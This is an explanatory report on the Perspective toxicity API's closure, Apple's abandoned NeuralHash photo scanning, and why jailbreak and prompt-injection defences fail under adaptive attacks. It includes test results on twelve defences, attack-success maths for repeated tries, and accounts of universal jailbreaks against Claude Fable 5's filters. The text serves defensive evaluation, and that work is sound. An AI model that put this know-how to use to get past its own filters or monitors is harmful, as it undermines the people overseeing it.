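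Combining signals helps most when they disappear by accident. If a website strips the manifest from 60% of pictures and damages the watermark in 5%, and the two events are independent, only 3% of pictures lose both. Someone who deliberately removes one signal will probably try to remove the other too. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods.

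Signing photographs can help show that real ones are genuine, as well as catch fakes. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. A secure camera signature could help a photographer in that situation, whereas an AI watermark can't. But Young and colleagues warn that as signatures become common, people may doubt pictures without one, including genuine evidence of atrocities from witnesses who had no suitable device.

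## Why were Perspective and Apple's photo scanning given up?

Perspective and Apple's photo scanning were meant to find harmful material, whether or not AI had made it. Jigsaw gives falling demand as its reason for closing Perspective on 31 December 2026. Apple dropped its scanning plan before launch, citing the risk of surveillance. Neither company blamed poor accuracy, although outside researchers had found errors in both tools.

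### How Perspective scored comments

Jigsaw and another Google team launched Perspective in February 2017. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the teams had collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. A model trained on these ratings gave each new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for attributes such as threats, insults and profanity.

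Users often read a Perspective score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, takes 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute this reading because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic. If 70% of the comments that score 0.7 in such a set are toxic, then on a forum where only 5% of all comments are toxic, a comment with the same score would have about an 11% chance of being toxic.

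Perspective's model received only the text of a comment, not who had written it or what it was replying to. It also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw left out of its published documentation.

The plug-in for Discourse forums could ask people to reconsider a comment before they posted it, or flag it for moderators afterwards. Its guide suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for the request and 0.9 for the flag, since a mistaken request does less harm than a mistaken flag. The guide also cautions that the standard model would flag friendly swearing.

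### Who relied on it

According to OODA Loop, the New York Times announced in June 2017 that Perspective would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. Vox Media and Spain's El País also used the tool, and by 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day.

Perspective was free and worked in 18 languages, which made it popular with researchers too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, researchers compared it with other detectors or tested it against labelled data. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discussions in 50, and to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29. The other 18 papers were critiques.

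### What outsiders found

On 24 February 2017, within weeks of the launch, Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's demonstration website. The sentences scored between 79% and 91%, but small edits that left the insults readable lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. Negating the sentences barely lowered the scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%.

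In this adaptive test, the researchers could see each score and try again. The nine sentences show that evasion was possible, but they can't be used to work out an error rate for ordinary comments. At the time, Perspective's developers described it as early-stage research.

Another problem, which Jigsaw itself reported in 2018, was that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this bias, and the same paper found that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020.

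Dialect caused similar errors. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

In December 2018, the researchers also used Perspective to score large collections of tweets and measured how closely the toxicity scores tracked the use of African American English. In two collections built for research on abusive language, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In random tweets from two broader collections, they were only 0.06 and 0.04. The bias was clear in the kind of tweets moderators argue about but slight in everyday ones. The paper's headline figure, that African American English tweets were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive,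 applies to classifiers the researchers trained themselves, not to Perspective.

These correlations can't be turned into a false positive rate, because the people who labelled the tweets may have shared the bias. Sap and colleagues tested this by telling some raters which dialect a tweet appeared to be in. The average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Biased ratings might explain Perspective's errors too, but outsiders can't check, because Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were.

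The gaps between languages could be even larger. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. On real-world data, Perspective detected hate speech poorly, but better than academic models did.

### Updates that changed published results

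Jigsaw had good reasons to keep retraining Perspective, since slurs change and the model had biases to correct. Moderators benefited from the improvements, but researchers comparing scores from different years needed to know whether the model had changed. Jigsaw provided no version numbers, and although it announced updates on a mailing list, it warned that it couldn't announce every one.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores for the same text changed over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models will continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020, and 21,744 counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023,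 only 11,676 did.

This also distorted comparisons between AI models. HELM, a widely used benchmark, scored each model's output only once, when the model joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. The researchers rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. Toxicity rates changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its output was the same. Its toxicity rate fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had such similar rates that a small change could move one many places.

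### Is falling demand the real reason?

On 8 January 2026, the GitHub user qixils (2026) posted in *Add Perspective API* an email that Jigsaw had sent to Perspective's users. Jigsaw linked lower demand for Perspective to advances in AI and wrote that its own mission was also changing. It would stop accepting new users about a month later and would not help existing users move to another service.

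The explanation is plausible. A website can now give its own rules to a general-purpose language model and have it check comments, taking the conversation into account. In the Discourse plug-in's discussion thread, one contributor wrote that their customers already did this. Another had tried one of Google's Gemini models but found it inadequate for their community, and had no toxicity tool except Perspective.

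But Jigsaw's notice contains no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how far demand has fallen or why. Better AI may not be the only cause. Hartmann and colleagues describe how social media platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their rules since 2024, which would also reduce the need for a tool like Perspective. Poor accuracy is a less likely explanation, because the main criticisms had been public for years while Jigsaw kept the service running.

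### What the closure breaks

Websites can replace Perspective with another tool, but they can't simply keep their old settings. The same threshold of 0.9 could flag far more or far fewer comments on the new tool, so each site will have to measure its error rates again.

The loss is harder for researchers to repair. After 31 December nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or rerun an old experiment to check its scores. A language model released in 2027 therefore can't be compared with earlier ones on a benchmark that depends on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so others can still study the tool's biases and compare a replacement with it on those texts.

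The substitutes for Perspective have related problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. OpenAI can change its free moderation service without researchers noticing, as Jigsaw could with Perspective.

Perspective's errors may also outlast it in the AI models developed with it. Developers used it to filter training data, which would have removed a disproportionate amount of African American English, and then to grade the finished models. A model that handled the dialect badly as a result could still get an excellent toxicity score. Human raters from the affected communities would be more likely to notice the problem.

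### How Apple's scanning would have worked

Apple's system had a narrower task than Perspective. It would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud for copies of images that child safety organisations had already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple announced it in August 2021 and said it would arrive later that year.

The ordinary hash in a C2PA record changes if a single pixel changes. Apple needed a code that would stay the same when someone resized a picture or turned it black and white. Its NeuralHash algorithm was a perceptual hash, designed to give similar-looking images the same code and different images different codes. It was not a classifier and couldn't recognise new abuse images, so a family photo of a child in the bath should not have matched anything.

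Apple (2021) described the process in its *Security Threat Model Review*:

1. Child safety organisations supply hashes of known CSAM. Apple uses only those that at least two organisations, under different governments, have supplied.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone compares its hash with an encrypted copy of this list. The encryption hides the result from the phone and its owner.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which holds the result and a version of the picture, for example a low-resolution copy.
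4. Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. Each match supplies part of a key, and too few parts reveal nothing.
5. A second, secret hash checks the matches, and then a person looks at them. If the reviewer confirms that they are CSAM, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation.

### One in a trillion

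Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) puts the system's error rate at less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. At that rate, a billion accounts would produce less than one mistake every thousand years on average.

The figure comes from a calculation. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the hashes of known CSAM and found three false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If errors are independent, the number of false matches in a photo library follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least *t* of them is

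P = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over all k from *t* upwards,

where λ is the number of photos multiplied by the error rate. For an enormous library of a million photos, λ is 1, and the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Chance that an innocent library of a million photos reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1 match | 63% |
| 5 matches | 1 in 270 |
| 10 matches | 1 in 9 million |
| 15 matches | 1 in 3 trillion |
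| 30 matches | 1 in 7 × 10³² |

A threshold of 15 would have been enough for this library. Apple chose 30 because it assumed every library was larger than the largest one on its service. By the same formula, the risk would reach one in a trillion only in a library of more than 5 million photos.

Apple also tested about 500,000 adult pornographic images and found no false matches. The test was too small to confirm the assumed rate for such images, since a rate of six in a million could also have produced no false matches. Even at that rate, someone would need over 900,000 such images to reach a one-in-a-trillion risk of being wrongly flagged.

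The formula's weak point is its assumption that false matches are independent. Someone who takes 30 nearly identical photos of one scene might get 30 false matches from a single coincidence. The second hash and the human reviewer, which the formula doesn't include, would then have to prevent the mistake.

Apple reported only false matches. Neither of its two documents gives a true positive rate for altered CSAM images.

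### Collisions within weeks

On 18 August 2021 a developer, Asuhariet Yvgar, announced that he had extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of the iPhone's software. Another user soon produced a collision, two different images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). A day later Roboflow's *NeuralHash collisions* (2021) reported two more collisions, between unmanipulated images in ImageNet, a large public image collection.

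Apple replied that Yvgar had extracted a generic version, not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, expected the final version to have collisions too.

The collisions were weaker evidence against Apple's system than they seemed. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would have needed hashes from the CSAM list, which Apple had encrypted, and at least 30 matching images in the victim's account. The images would also have had to pass a second hash check and convince a human reviewer. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver told Motherboard that attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the only real surprise was that NeuralHash was already on people's devices.

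Later research gives more reason to doubt NeuralHash itself. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that only about 65,000 hashes were enough to find several collisions between different human faces. An ideal hash of the same length would need about 280 trillion. Those 65,000 images form about 2 billion pairs, so the collisions don't mean that a typical portrait would match something on Apple's list. But they suggest that false matches are concentrated in certain kinds of picture, which an average over 100 million mixed photographs would hide. The paper also reports that NeuralHash often failed to match images that it should have matched.

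### From delay to abandonment

Better hashing wouldn't have satisfied most of Apple's opponents. The system would have searched for any image on its list, and critics feared that governments would demand additions. The digital rights group EFF called the plan a "backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship". Balu and Nellis (2021) reported for Reuters that more than 90 policy and rights groups asked Apple to abandon its plans.

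Apple defended its system partly on technical grounds. Requiring two organisations under different governments to list an image before it was added would make it harder for one state to add images secretly, and outside auditors could check the list. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other material, but that promise depended on its ability to resist a government, which the technology could not guarantee.

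Supporters said the plan might protect children. In *Apple's fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer*, Chloe Setter of the WeProtect Global Alliance, a child protection coalition that includes Apple, welcomed a way to detect CSAM in an encrypted environment. Setter noted that encryption had long made this difficult.

On 3 September 2021 Apple postponed the features to "collect input and make improvements" over the coming months. Green supported the delay and told AP that "you need to build support before you launch something like this", according to DW's *Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool*.

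Apple's website still listed the scanning for "later this year" until 10 December. IAPP's *Apple removes CSAM references from its website* (2021) reports that Apple then removed all mention of it. A spokesperson told journalists that "nothing has changed" and that Apple had only delayed the feature.

Apple abandoned the plan on 7 December 2022, in a statement to news outlets. It said that after consulting experts it would invest more in Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude images in messages, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead*. Unlike the abandoned plan, that feature doesn't look for known CSAM or report anyone. The same month, Apple announced fully encrypted iCloud backups, which EFF had long demanded.

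Apple explained its decision to drop photo scanning in 2023 with the same argument its critics had made. According to MacRumors, Apple warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences" and of pressure to search encrypted messages as well.

### What did the companies owe people?

Jigsaw gave users of Perspective, a free service, almost a year's notice, far more than OpenAI gave users of its classifier. That is probably enough for most websites. Researchers have a stronger claim to further help, because Jigsaw encouraged them to use Perspective and their published results still depend on it.

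Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave to raters and its remaining data on scores. They also suggest handing the project to another organisation, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the nonprofit MLCommons. One argument against publishing the models is that people could use them to practise evading similar filters that websites still run, but this hardly applies to the raters' instructions or to a list of the dates on which Jigsaw changed the model.

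Researchers share the responsibility, because Pozzobon and colleagues had advised them in 2023 to record the date of every score and to rescore old text before comparing it with new results. They also proposed that benchmarks like HELM include a fixed set of sentences to be rescored whenever a new model is added, which would have revealed an unannounced update to Perspective.

Nobody depended on Apple's scanning, so Apple had no service to hand over. But it owed a timely explanation to the child safety groups that had hoped for the system and to the critics who had spent months arguing against it. After Apple delayed the system, they waited 15 months for a decision and until the following year for detailed reasons.

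Apple should also tell its customers what NeuralHash is for. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, it is still on all of Apple's devices, and the company hasn't disclosed its purpose.

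## Why do defences against malicious prompts score worse in later tests?

Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections tend to report that almost no attacks succeed, but later testers break the same defences most of the time. The defence usually hasn't changed in between. The first tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas the later testers adapted to the defence and made many more attempts. Hosseini and colleagues could see each score and try again when they tested Perspective in 2017, and people who attack AI models can often do the same.

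### An earlier lesson from image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers had already done worse in later tests. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

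The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported new tests of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven made adversarial examples hard for standard testing software to find but did not eliminate them. The researchers defeated six of these defences completely and one partly. An eighth did much better, classifying 47% of the altered pictures correctly, and the test did not disprove its developers' claims.

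By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all, often with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Developers had commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

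How much an adaptive test reveals depends on how hard the tester tries to break the defence, and developers have little incentive to keep attacking their own work. Defenders also have more to prove than attackers, as Athalye and colleagues point out, because they have to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of tester

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that developers of language model defences had forgotten this lesson. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences of four kinds:

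- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds wording chosen to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign further train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that run alongside the model.
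- Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden checks that an attacker isn't supposed to know about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injections.

Three of the four testing methods were automated. One used the model's internal calculations, one learned by reinforcement (training on its own successes and failures), and one was a search program that kept revising its most promising attempts. The fourth was an online competition in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers used only the methods they thought most likely to work.

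They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The search program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The last column counts only the scenarios that the search program broke.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search program | Median tries to first success |
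|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and 96% against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case the researchers tried.

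The paper reports that the fixed attack had a success rate "as low as 1%" against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from only one pairing, Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against that model with no added defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it succeeded 28% of the time.

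The low static score was therefore mostly due to the model. This is even clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a product that did nothing would have got a perfect score. The search program broke GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have helped a little, although the search program's results vary a lot from run to run.

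The human competitors did best. In each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them.

However, most of the competitors' submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but the competitors still got past it.

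Other teams have found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because the fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test covered only 40 that were known to be vulnerable. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team whose attacks also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

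### What repeated tries do to a success rate

MELON's 0.4% illustrates a general problem with success rates per try. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 150 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
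| 5% | 40% | 99.95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 78% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% |

If a defence stops 99% of tries, an attacker who makes 150 tries has a 78% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the attacker's success rate per try to about 1 in 15,000.

Repeated attacks on a model are rarely independent of each other. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, a 4.7% success rate on each would have produced 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100.

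The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average rate is 1%, but after 150 tries the attacker has broken only 48% of the scenarios, not the 78% given by the formula. The formula overestimates the success of repeated tries whenever scenarios differ in this way.

A developer could also truthfully report very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on the setting and the number of attempts tested. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

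The formula can also give too low a figure, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues had an AI attacker revise its prompts after each round of ten. Against a version of the sandwich defence, the attacker's success rate was 0.4% over the first 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds.

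### Did an output filter really stop everything?

Deep and colleagues gave a model three secrets in its hidden instructions and had an attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. After 25 rounds most of the defences still looked fairly strong, but four that relied on the model to follow security instructions had severe leaks between rounds 49 and 277. A screen that checked users' prompts before they reached the model failed even sooner, at round 39.

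The exception was output filtering, in which ordinary software checked each answer and blocked it if it contained text from the hidden instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, whether it was used alone or with the other defences. However, the paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

The filter's score of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it appears. The scoring program counted a secret as leaked only if its exact text appeared in the answer, and the filter used the same kind of text match to block answers, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret in altered form.

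The filter's task was also unusually easy, because the operator knew exactly which words to block. Nobody can list every dangerous answer a model might give. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and that the paper recommends.

Still, the study supports the narrower conclusion that a fixed check outside the model is safer than instructing the model to keep a secret. It also gives some support to combining defences. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none extracted a whole secret.

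To test a combination of defences, the attacks have to be adapted to the whole combination. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran adaptive tests on detectors from his own open-source project. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none of 20 afterwards. A second detector also caught none after adaptation, but the project's full set of detectors caught all 20 of the attacks that had got past this second one. Those attacks were adapted only to the single detector, so for the full set this was closer to a static test. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked when they combined several filters.

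### Restricting what the assistant can do

Nasr and colleagues left out one important group of defences, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any outside material. Planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios. The failure of all twelve defences they tested therefore doesn't mean that no defence works.

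Related designs check each action against rules based on the user's request, so they don't have to recognise the malicious text. For example, if the user asked for a summary of an email, the rules might let the assistant read messages but not send money.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences that restrict the assistant's actions with six that change the prompt or filter text. In the adaptive test, three of the four kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11% for every type of task. The fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five models.

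The filters did worse, especially when users left decisions to the material the assistant was reading. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attacker beat the PIGuard filter 17% of the time when the user had specified the task in full, and 54% of the time when the user had asked for something like "do everything on this online to-do list". In the second case, the assistant is supposed to follow instructions from the list, so a filter has little basis for telling a planted instruction from a real one.

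Few people have run adaptive tests on defences that restrict actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports one on Progent, which limits the tools an assistant can use. A fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

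That last figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The researchers, who work for a company building similar products, used one hand-written attack on one small model and call the result a single data point. With Progent, the share of tasks the assistant completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%. Rules about actions can't prevent every harm, because a planted instruction could still make the assistant write a misleading summary that the user might act on.

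### Are the test attackers too strong?

Developers can reply that few products will face an attacker like the ones in these studies. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and gave the search program each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, but a company choosing a filter for its customer service chatbot may care more about how hard it is to break. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

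Making attackers try more times is also useful. In Anthropic's adaptive test of its browser assistant, new safeguards cut attacks' success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. If those were rates for independent tries, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average to succeed, instead of 12 or 13. Someone who needs 71 tries is easier to notice, and the company can suspend an account after repeated jailbreak attempts.

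Limiting an attacker's attempts works less well against prompt injection. An attacker can plant instructions on a public web page, where every visitor's assistant gives them another try. They can also practise first on their own account, perhaps with a different company's model.

An attacker doesn't need the resources that Nasr and colleagues assumed. In the *AutoDojo* test, Ma and colleagues didn't tell the attacker which defence was running and allowed only six rounds of revision. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against PIGuard still rose from 0% with a fixed attack to 28% with the adaptive one. It rose to only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even a modest adaptive test should be run on more than one model.

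Models themselves have become more resistant. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. In Gray Swan's broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. But in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that even the most resistant current model they tested resisted attacks in fewer scenarios as the attacker's budget grew.

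A defence can in principle be useful by making attacks take more effort, but a developer who relies on this argument should show how much more effort they take. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of tries before an attack succeeded from 13 to 14, which is almost no protection. PIGuard raised it to 46, but the assistant then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

A static test can't reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how many tries an attacker needs. It is still useful as an easy first check, since a defence that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. One list of attacks isn't enough, though, because *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that did well on one benchmark often did badly on others.

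## What happened to the filters on Claude Fable 5 and Grok after launch?

Once a company releases an AI model with a filter, anyone can try to get past the filter and adjust after each failure, so the launch becomes a very large adaptive test. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when a reported bypass led to a US government order, and Anthropic switched the model off. These are the main dates in 2026:

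| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden filter visible to users |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access, and Anthropic disables the model for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity filter |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology filter |
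| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discloses a pause in the general release of new frontier models |

### How a filter around a model works

Fable 5's filters are classifiers that run alongside the main model and check both requests and answers. If they flag something, Fable 5 tells the user and hands the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing as many products do. Anthropic calls this handoff a fallback.

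At launch, the filters on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic relied on them to make the model safe enough for the public. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations, mainly for defending computer systems.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this "safety margin" gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks material from the margin, which is unlikely to do much damage. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block more harmless requests.

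### The public challenge of 2025

Anthropic introduced this kind of filter in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes training the classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain.

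In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this version of the filter refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points compared with the unfiltered model.

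The clean result came from a version that was too strict for ordinary use. Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration of the practical version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one.

Outside experts have kept finding universal jailbreaks since then. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". The institute has also reported progress by developers. According to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

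### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A footnote defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or other tool that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

This describes only what testers had found by 9 June. It doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, or jailbreaks that work only for particular requests. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It also disclosed that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing.

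Participants in the 2025 challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or two if the borderline case counts. If testers found them at the same rate against Fable 5, they would find none in 1,000 hours 76% of the time, or 58% with the borderline case included. The bounty result is therefore compatible with filters no stronger than those of 2025.

Hours are also a crude measure, because a specialist may achieve more in an afternoon than a hundred amateurs in a week. But the number of attackers matters too, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of them spent an hour attacking the filters, together they would spend more hours than participants did in the whole bounty.

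Two other launch results came from easier tests. In a static test, an unnamed partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also showed that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that evaluation.

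Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped real misuse, so it isn't a false positive rate. It does set an upper limit on the share of sessions that the filters wrongly interrupted.

The share of fallbacks that were mistakes could still have been very high. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions triggered a fallback and one of the 1,000 involved attempted misuse, at least 39 of the 40 fallbacks would have been mistakes. An average over all users also hides large differences between them, since a biologist might see fallbacks all day while a novelist might never see one.

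### The filter that users couldn't see

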